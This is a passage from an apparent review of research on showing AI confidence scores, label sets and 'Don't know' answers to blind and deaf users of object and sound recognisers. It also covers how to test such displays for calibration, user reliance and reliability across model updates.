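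Each participant worked with one of three classifiers. One was much less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top label. The others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's first answer |
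|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant change | 41% higher |
| More accurate | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. If people were right 70% of the time without scores, seeing the best classifier's scores would raise that to about 73%, and seeing the worst classifier's would lower it to about 64%.

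The display seems to have helped people keep a correct first answer when the best classifier was unsure, but with the worst classifier it led them to give up their own answers more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect poor calibration was the cause, because the worst classifier's scores matched its accuracy least well. That classifier was also the least accurate, so they could not separate the effects of calibration and accuracy. Some of the effect may also have come from the alternative labels shown in the display.

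The researchers trained the two better classifiers on noisy images but not the worst one, so the noise was unfamiliar to it. If an assistive product recogniser's scores stay high on dim or blurred photos, showing those scores could likewise do more harm than showing the label alone.

### Learning to correct a biased score

People might learn to adjust for a biased confidence score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. After each of the 50 trials, they learned whether their decision was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

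The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores followed one of four patterns. They were reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed, with lower scores when the AI was more likely to be right.

| Scores | Correct decisions, first 10 trials | Correct decisions, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

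People learned to adjust for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use reasonable ones. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of that group failed, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short formula. If *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that the person takes it to mean, then

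log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give to the score. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, they take the score at face value. The outcome *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. After each answer, the person changes *b* by a learning rate times *g* − *v* and adjusts *w* in a similar way.

Suppose a user with a learning rate of 0.3 takes a 90% score at face value, then learns that the answer was wrong. The difference g − v is −0.9, so *b* falls by 0.27. Counting only this change, the user will take the next 90% to mean about 87%. A correct answer would have raised *b* by only 0.03, because the user expected it. People therefore learn the most from the system's confident mistakes, if they discover them.

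### Learning without the right answer

A blind person often doesn't find out whether a label was right, in which case there is no *g* to learn from. Worse, a mistake that the person doesn't notice looks like a success. Let *a* be the true share of correct labels at some score and *d* the share of wrong labels that the user detects. If the user assumes that every other label was right, the app will seem to be right a share

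1 − d × (1 − a)

of the time. Hong and Kacorri's blind participants caught about half of their app's errors. At that rate, an app that is right on 60% of the labels it gives at 90% confidence will seem right on 80% of them. Experience would correct only a third of the 30-point exaggeration, however long the person used the app.

The errors people discover also depend on which labels they check. Someone who checks only low-scoring labels will get almost no feedback about high-scoring ones. That person could use an overconfident app for years without learning that labels scored "95%" are right less than 95% of the time.

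In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. Blind people do something similar when they try an app on familiar objects. This is a sensible test of whether the app can name soup cans, but success with familiar cans is weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar one.

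Lessons can also come more slowly in everyday use. Participants in the dots experiment completed the whole study, including 50 lessons, in about nine minutes. A household that gets three smoke alarm alerts a month would need more than a year to get 50, and an update to the recogniser during that time could change what the scores mean.

Users sometimes find out in daily life whether the system was right, as when a blind person opens the can or a deaf person walks to the kitchen and sees the microwave's light. They could learn from such cases that the scores are generally too high, but the scores still wouldn't help them tell a drill from a doorbell if both get 90%.

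### How people act on a percentage

Even if developers correct the score themselves, people may not act differently. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one on rain forecasts with 150 people and one on loan applications with 175. In the first, participants saw a chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, participants rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating afterwards. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

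Calibration reduced the average gap between the rain forecasts and what happened from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, and the gap for loans from 6.4 to 0.6. Participants' actions followed the predictions about as closely with calibrated scores as with the original ones. However, the original gaps were fairly small. Lyu and colleagues measured gaps of 20 points or more with unknown classes, and correcting errors that large might affect people's actions more.

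Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of decision-making by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The standard formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where *p* is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and γ sets how strong the distortion is. With the researchers' value of 0.71, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers therefore reversed the formula and displayed more extreme numbers, so that people would perceive the calibrated ones.

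In both experiments, people's actions followed the predictions significantly more closely with this adjustment than with calibration alone. The adjustment did not change how much people said they trusted the system, so a designer who measured only reported trust would have missed the effect.

Closer agreement between predictions and actions is good only if the predictions are accurate. For the lorry that a watch reported as a smoke alarm at 77%, the adjustment would raise the displayed confidence to almost 90%, making the mistake more convincing. Answers displayed at 90% would be right only about 79% of the time. People who get feedback might learn to discount the exaggerated numbers, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, and the benefit could then fade.

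People under pressure may barely use a displayed confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams with AI partners. For some questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. With the AI systems' help, the teams went from 43% correct on their first answers to 82% on their final ones.

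The confidence scores contributed little to this improvement. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35%, and confidence scores in only 2%. When they relied on confidence scores, they were right about half the time. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it despite the higher score for carbon.

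Different developers built these systems, so their scores were not comparable, and it was reasonable for players to ignore them. The study can't show whether players would have used better scores more, because it was observational and its questions deliberately targeted known weaknesses of AI systems.

When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A blind person who wrongly expects pears may be just as reluctant to give up that belief once one app has confirmed it.

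### Showing a set of possible labels

A system can show every plausible label instead of a score. Conformal prediction chooses this set of labels so that it contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 95%. It works with any classifier, even one with badly calibrated scores, but the developer needs labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on.

Suppose a developer has 99 such photos of products. For each photo, the classifier ranks the labels by probability, and the developer adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking until the right label is included. If the classifier gives a can of Diet Coke 60% for Coca-Cola and 25% for Diet Coke, the sum for that photo is 85%. The developer then sorts the 99 sums and uses the 95th smallest, say 92%, as the threshold.

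When a user takes a new photo, the app adds labels to a set, starting with the highest-ranked, until their combined share reaches at least 92%. If Coca-Cola has 97%, the set contains only that label. If the shares are 60% for Coca-Cola, 25% for Diet Coke and 8% for Coke Zero, the set contains all three. A large set indicates low classifier confidence.

The guarantee holds if the new photo comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its sum is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than their 95th smallest, in which case the set contains the right label.

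The 95% guarantee is an average over all photos. It would still hold if the set contained the right label for 99% of sharp photos and 79% of blurred ones, as long as four in five photos were sharp. It fails if users take more blurred photos than the developer did, because the new photos no longer come from the same source. The set also can't contain the right label if the product belongs to no known class. If 30% of photos show such products, the set will contain the right label for only about 67% of all photos.

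Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examines how people rely on a model after the data have shifted. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues tested whether label sets help in that situation in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four images were ordinary, and 12 had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. People saw no predictions, the top label with its score, the top ten labels with scores, or a label set without scores. They could also search the full list of labels.

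The table gives the estimated share of correct answers. An image counted as easy or hard according to how well the classifier did on it.

| Images | Top label | Top ten | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, small sets (8 labels on average) | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Degraded, easy | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Degraded, hard, smaller sets (30 labels) | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Degraded, hard, larger sets (91 labels) | 41% | 30% | 51% |

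Label sets did best on the hard images, though the estimates for the ordinary ones overlap. The top label alone was better on easy images. The researchers think a long set makes people work through many wrong labels, so they may miss the right one even when it is in the set.

People who saw no predictions got 24% of the images in the third group right and 52% of those in the fourth. The top label was almost always wrong for both groups, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no predictions. For the hardest images, people who saw the label set did no better than people who saw no predictions. The researchers suggest withholding predictions for such images, which amounts to answering "Don't know".

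The sets might have done worse with different images. Every degraded image showed a known class, and for the hard ones in the experiment the sets still contained the right label 90% of the time. No one tested what people do when a set can't contain the right answer, and they may well pick the most plausible label in it.

Long sets would also be impractical for most assistive uses. A list of 30 two-word labels takes 18 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute and would not fit on a watch screen. A short set can still be useful if the user has another way to choose between the labels.

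### Low confidence on inputs from unknown classes

One experiment included inputs outside the known classes. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had 130 people supervise a classifier of cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 labelled pictures for 18 seconds. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow one meant less. Five labels in each round were wrong, all with yellow borders, and participants lost money for every error that remained.

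Half the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs. The others saw them on animals such as squirrels, which the classifier had no label for and which participants could relabel as "other". The second group felt that they understood better how the system worked, but they rated its performance no higher and were no more willing to rely on it. They corrected errors faster but corrected fewer of them. So people can find doubt about an unknown class easier to understand without making better use of it.

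In the experiment, yellow borders marked every error, which no real recogniser can reliably do, and there was no comparison group without borders. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work that comes closer to testing the value of such a signal. In that work, people performed better and decided faster with models designed to be less confident on errors and unfamiliar inputs than with ordinary models.

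Two other studies also suggest that telling people when an input is unusual can improve on a confidence score that ignores the possibility. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of how unfamiliar an input was into a confidence score for health applications. The score helped participants use only high-scoring results to make a medical decision. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes experiments in which people made predictions with an AI's help on data that included outliers. Warnings and endorsements together brought their predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones.

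### When people cannot inspect the input

Participants who labelled noisy images or supervised the cat and dog classifier could see the pictures. A sighted person who sees a squirrel labelled "cat" can tell that the label is wrong without the yellow border. A blind person may have only a spoken version of the border to rely on. Reliable confidence scores could therefore help blind users more than they helped these participants, and unreliable scores could harm them more.

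In some experiments, participants had no useful evidence to inspect. Nizri and colleagues showed rain forecasts without weather data, and Li and Steyvers showed dots that gave no useful information. Their findings about how people interpret and learn from numbers are therefore easier to apply to blind and deaf users, although the comparison is limited because participants always learned the outcome.

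The closest match is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, for example as "the pink spiral", and an AI model selects one from 24 similar pieces and places it. The person can't see which piece the model chose. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges from this task and asked whether the model had placed the right piece and what they would do next.

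People who saw only the model's original message, which often just repeated the instruction, accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. Another group read messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong placements. This group accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones, and caught errors about as well as people who could see the model's board.

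This suggests that words can partly replace a missing sense, which is encouraging for assistive technology. But the researchers had used their knowledge of the correct pieces to decide where to express doubt. In a further group, they based the same expressions of doubt on the model's own uncertainty, which distinguished wrong placements from right ones only slightly better than chance. People deferred to these warnings without making better decisions, and the warnings could do more harm than good.

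It may be easier to make a system describe an object precisely than to make it express doubt in the right places. "A can with a yellow label and the word 'pears'" gives a blind person more to compare with what they know than "canned pears". The added detail won't help if the model has misread the word. Poelitz and colleagues' participants also knew which piece they had asked for, whereas someone identifying a can may have no idea what it should be.

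The participants in these experiments were also new to working without the missing information, whereas blind and deaf people have years of practice. Most of the experiments did not allow a second attempt. A participant who distrusted the model's income prediction could only guess, but a blind person can take another photo, so a low score can be useful to them even if they have no better answer yet.

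## Testing a confidence display before and after release

Developers can't predict from these experiments whether a particular display will help blind or deaf people, so they have to test it with its intended users. A score test measures how often answers are right at each confidence level the display can show. A user test measures whether people make better decisions with the display than without it. The score test should come first, because there is little point in studying how people respond to a "high" label if the answers labeled "high" are often wrong.

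### Using inputs that disabled people recorded

The score test needs inputs that intended users captured in their own surroundings. For photos, developers can start with public collections. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) introduced the first public vision dataset from blind people, who took photos and asked questions about them. Some of the questions can't be answered from the photos. *ORBIT* (2021) added 3,822 videos of 486 objects, filmed by blind and low-vision people on their phones. Some videos show an object alone, and others show it among other items.

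Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, on images from blind or low-vision users and on ordinary web images. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on the blind or low-vision users' images. The gap was 7 points for the best version and 23 for the worst.

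When CLIP had to choose among 20 labels for an object in a cluttered scene, it was right 51% of the time for everyday objects but 23% of the time for objects that only blind people use, such as guide canes. Captions in three large training collections mentioned assistive objects about 16 times less often than everyday ones, and training on more data did not close the gap. These results come from older models, but a developer can't assume that a newer one recognises a Braille note-taker as reliably as a television remote.

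Public collections can also leave out the inputs that matter most for a confidence display. Garg and colleagues needed photos whose contents they could verify, so they excluded any that most sighted raters found unrecognisable. They started labelling with 1,696 flawed product photos and kept 1,130, dropping, for example, those that showed only a barcode or left them unsure of the product. These exclusions were sensible for measuring captions, but an app should answer "Don't know" to many of the dropped photos. A test of confidence scores should keep such photos and count any confident product name as an error if the photo does not support it.

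These collections are also public and widely reused. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), for instance, uses 1,069 clips from *ORBIT*. Developers may have trained newer models on the collections, so a test should include some new photos.

Deaf people can collect sounds too. In *Toward User-Driven Sound Recognizer Personalization* (Goodman, Liu and colleagues, 2021), 14 deaf and hard-of-hearing people recorded 677 sounds in a week, under 243 labels. Sudden sounds were hard to capture. One participant recorded a siren from an online video because she couldn't stand outside and wait for one.

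But people chose these sounds, so a team can't use the collection to estimate how often a recogniser will receive sounds it wasn't trained to recognise. For that, the team needs unselected inputs, such as every alert the recogniser gives during a trial or every photo participants take in ordinary use.

### A score that is right 94% of the time, or 70.5%

Suppose a team collects 500 answers from a home sound recogniser in this way and finds out what each sound really was. The figures in this table are invented.

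| Level shown | Right, known inputs | Right, unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy on known inputs | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 141 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 94% | 70.5% |
| Medium | 70 of 100 | 0 of 60 | 70% | 44% |
| Low | 20 of 50 | 0 of 90 | 40% | 14% |

A test that used only known sounds would measure 94% accuracy for "high" labels. People at home see all 200 "high" labels, of which 141 are correct, so the accuracy for them is 70.5%.

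The table also shows what the team should change. Of the 59 wrong labels at "high", 50 came from unfamiliar sounds. Even a recogniser that never confused two known sounds would remove only the other nine, so the team should improve its check for unfamiliar sounds. Suppose a better check changes the label to "Don't know" for 40 of the 50 unfamiliar sounds, but also for 15 known sounds that the recogniser had labelled correctly. Users would lose those 15 useful labels, but "high" would be right 126 times out of 145, or 87%.

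If one neighbour's drill caused many of the errors, the team could add drills as a known class. If it can't improve the recogniser, it should at least stop calling this level "high" and tell users that about seven in ten of these labels are right. After any change, it should repeat the test on new recordings, because it chose the change based on the old ones.

The 70.5% is itself uncertain. If the 200 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

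1.96 × √(0.705 × 0.295 / 200) = 0.063, or about 6 percentage points

But answers from the same home are often alike, since one drill can cause ten errors. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per home and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 answers from each of ten homes and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 200 answers give only as much information as about 69 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 11 points. Recording in more homes would reduce the margin more than recording for longer in the same ten.

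### Measuring what people do with the display

The user test should compare three versions of the system. One shows labels alone, one adds the proposed display, and one says "Don't know" when the score is low and otherwise shows labels alone. All three should use the same recogniser, so that any difference comes from what people see or hear. Each participant can try all three, with the order varied between participants and different items of similar difficulty used for each version. Some of the items should be unfamiliar to the recogniser, in about the same proportion as in the score test.

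Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used a multi-step procedure in which people typically answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the advice, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. This procedure is better suited to answering exam questions than to identifying a can of soup, because a blind person holding an unopened can may have no first answer. Hong and Kacorri avoided the problem by asking participants whether each label was right.

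From those judgements, a team can calculate two rates:

- acceptance of right answers = right labels accepted / right labels given
- rejection of wrong answers = wrong labels rejected / wrong labels given

The team needs to measure both how often users accept correct results and how often they reject incorrect ones. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and a user who rejects everything scores the reverse.

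These rates leave out "Don't know" replies, so a system that answered only the easiest tenth of questions could look excellent. The team should also record whether each task ended in a correct identification, a wrong one or none, and how long it took. Time matters because taking photos is already slow. Nearly half of the people in Garg and colleagues' survey said it took two to four minutes to get the product information they wanted, and most needed two or three photos. A display that prompts one more photo for every can might not be worth the trouble, even if it catches a few errors. Participants can also rate their effort.

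Small tests can reliably detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of wrong labels that users reject, a team needs about 55 wrong labels per version, even if every judgement is independent. At the 24% error rate of Hong and Kacorri's app, that means about 230 labels per version. Twelve participants would each have to judge about 19 labels for each of three versions.

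### How a display can halve overreliance and still do harm

Here is an invented result for 200 labels, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong:

| | Labels alone | Labels with display |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 152 of 160 (95%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 172 of 200 (86%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |

The display halved overreliance, cutting the number of wrong labels people accepted from 20 to 10. But it also made them reject 24 more correct labels, so they made 14 more mistakes overall.

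Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let accepting a wrong label be *w* times as bad as rejecting a right one. The total harm is then 20*w* + 8 with labels alone and 10*w* + 32 with the display, so the display reduces harm only when *w* is above 2.4. For soup, where a wrong label might be no worse than a needless second photo, the display does more harm than good. For medicine, where *w* might be 20 or more, it helps. A team that calculated one average over soup and medicine could reject a display that should be on for medicine and off for soup.

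*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered law-school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. Some saw a reminder to verify the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted in red, and some got advice that left them to work out the final answer themselves. On the law-school questions, both the highlighting and the indirect advice made people better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow right advice less often, but this was not statistically significant. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law-school questions. None of the three significantly changed how well people did on either task.

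Bo and colleagues summarise reliance by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. In the invented table, this ratio rises from 1.9 (0.95 / 0.50) to 3.2 (0.80 / 0.25) with the display, although people made worse decisions. A team that reported only the ratio would call the display a success, so teams should also report both rates and the harm.

A design meant to help users does not reliably do so. In their review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

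### Why trust and preference ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they like or trust a display takes much less work than checking hundreds of their decisions, but people can give high ratings to a system whose errors they don't notice. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used a photo app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. On average, they rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Yet 22.2% of the answers to their questions were wrong, and the app declined to answer another 10.8%. Some errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose of 200mg instead of 100mg.

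Satisfaction ratings can reflect a large difference between two systems. The app's first descriptions of photos were highly accurate, and participants were more satisfied than those in the team's earlier study of an app with an older, much less accurate model. But ratings can't show whether someone accepted the right dose and rejected the wrong one.

A person may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis point out. For example, a deaf person alone at night might distrust a watch's smoke alarm alerts but still get up for every one. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people will keep a display switched on.

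### Finding the truth when participants can't perceive it

Participants often can't tell researchers whether a label was right, so the team needs another way to check. The simplest way with objects is to choose them in advance, as Hong and Kacorri did. Tests with medicines should use empty packets so that nobody takes the wrong tablets.

A hearing person can identify sounds on the spot, as when Jain and colleagues tested ProtoSound in 56 places, or from recordings later. Hearing people are sometimes unsure too. Goodman and colleagues report that when hearing researchers checked 338 of the recordings from the 14 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, they heard the labelled sound in 92.0%, found it missing from 3.6% and could not decide about 4.4%, including one labelled "Oil and garlic". Listeners therefore need an "unclear" option, and a second listener should check some of the recordings.

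A recogniser's records contain only the sounds it detected, so researchers need another way to count its misses, such as staging events. If a helper rings the doorbell at times the participant doesn't know in advance, researchers can count both the rings the watch missed and the alerts the participant ignored. They should not reveal the right answers until the trial is over, or participants will learn from feedback they wouldn't get in daily life.

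### Why a trial should last for weeks

People may pay close attention to a new display for an hour and ignore it a month later. Bo and colleagues warn that their reminder might stop working once people get used to it, and their participants typically finished in under ten minutes. Attention declined over the three weeks of *Not There Yet*, which a single session would have missed.

A longer trial can measure this change if the staged events continue throughout. Suppose people with the display go to the door for 90% of staged rings in the first week and 60% in the fourth. If the fall is just as steep with labels alone, false alarms are the likely cause, and the display has not stopped people from ignoring alerts. If the fall is steeper with the display, people may be learning to ignore alerts marked "low" and so missing real visitors. People could also get better at using the confidence levels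 as they learn what the levels mean.

Participation can vary widely in a long trial. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected between 5 and 62 diary entries per person, partly over the US holiday season, when some participants were travelling. Frequent users can dominate an average. If one person gets 54 of 60 answers right and another gets 2 of 5, the pooled accuracy is 86%, but the average of their individual rates is 65%. A team should report both figures.

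### Updates that change what a score means

Users learn when they can trust an app, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a definition of an update that avoids this. Let h₁ be the old model and h₂ the new one. Let m(x) mean that the user trusts the system on input x, and A(x, u) that u is the right answer for x. The update is compatible with what the user has learned if, for every x,

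m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x))

An updated model must be right wherever the old model was right and the user trusted it. Suppose an old model names 800 of 1,000 test products correctly and a new one names 850. The new model fixes 100 errors but makes 50 new ones, all on soup cans. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but a user who mostly buys soup and stopped checking the labels months ago is worse off.

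An update can satisfy this definition and still make a confidence display less reliable. If the new model gives the same labels but raises the scores of the wrong ones, more wrong labels will be shown as "high". The team should keep a fixed set of inputs with verified labels, including unfamiliar inputs, and recalculate the share of correct labels at each confidence level before every update. If the share at "high" falls from 87% to 75%, the team can raise the threshold for "high" until the share returns to 87%, or delay the update if no threshold achieves that. An app that uses another company's model needs the same test on a regular schedule, because that company may change the model without any action by the app developer.

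### New surroundings, private logs and different users

A fixed test set can't include next year's appliances or the sounds of a new home. A change in the share of answers at each confidence level is a warning sign that is easy to track. In the invented table, 40% of answers were "high". If that rises to 60% in a month without an update, the inputs have probably changed. Users may have more familiar sounds around them, or an unfamiliar sound may have started getting high scores, so someone has to check a sample to find out. Deaf users who move house can do part of this checking themselves by ringing the new doorbell and running the microwave.

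Checking a sample requires recordings or photos, which are often private. The logs in *Not There Yet* listed recognised sounds, times and interactions with the app but contained no continuous audio. This protected the privacy of participants and the people around them, but nobody could later check whether a sound labelled "smoke alarm" really was one. The researchers had no figures for accuracy in daily use and recommended that future studies measure it. Goodman and colleagues told participants not to record speech, but one participant recorded his partner calling his name so that the recogniser could learn it for emergencies.

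Photos can be just as sensitive. Some in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diaries showed salary information and medical labels with full names. More than half of the respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey said they would mostly use AI without human help when personal privacy mattered most. Having company staff review users' photos would remove one of their main reasons for choosing the app.

A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary users' recordings on their devices and upload only counts, such as how many labels appeared at each confidence level and how often people took another photo. A smaller group of paid volunteers can agree to share full recordings for checking, and can delete any of them first. Volunteers may differ from other users, though. All 20 diary participants were experts with such apps, so a display that suited them might confuse a beginner.

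A team should report results separately for people with some sight or hearing and people with none, for beginners and experienced users, and for everyday and assistive objects. Someone with a little sight may notice from an object's colour that its label is wrong, and so not be misled when the display shows high confidence. If most of the volunteers have some sight, the average will look good even if people with no sight are accepting more wrong labels than before.
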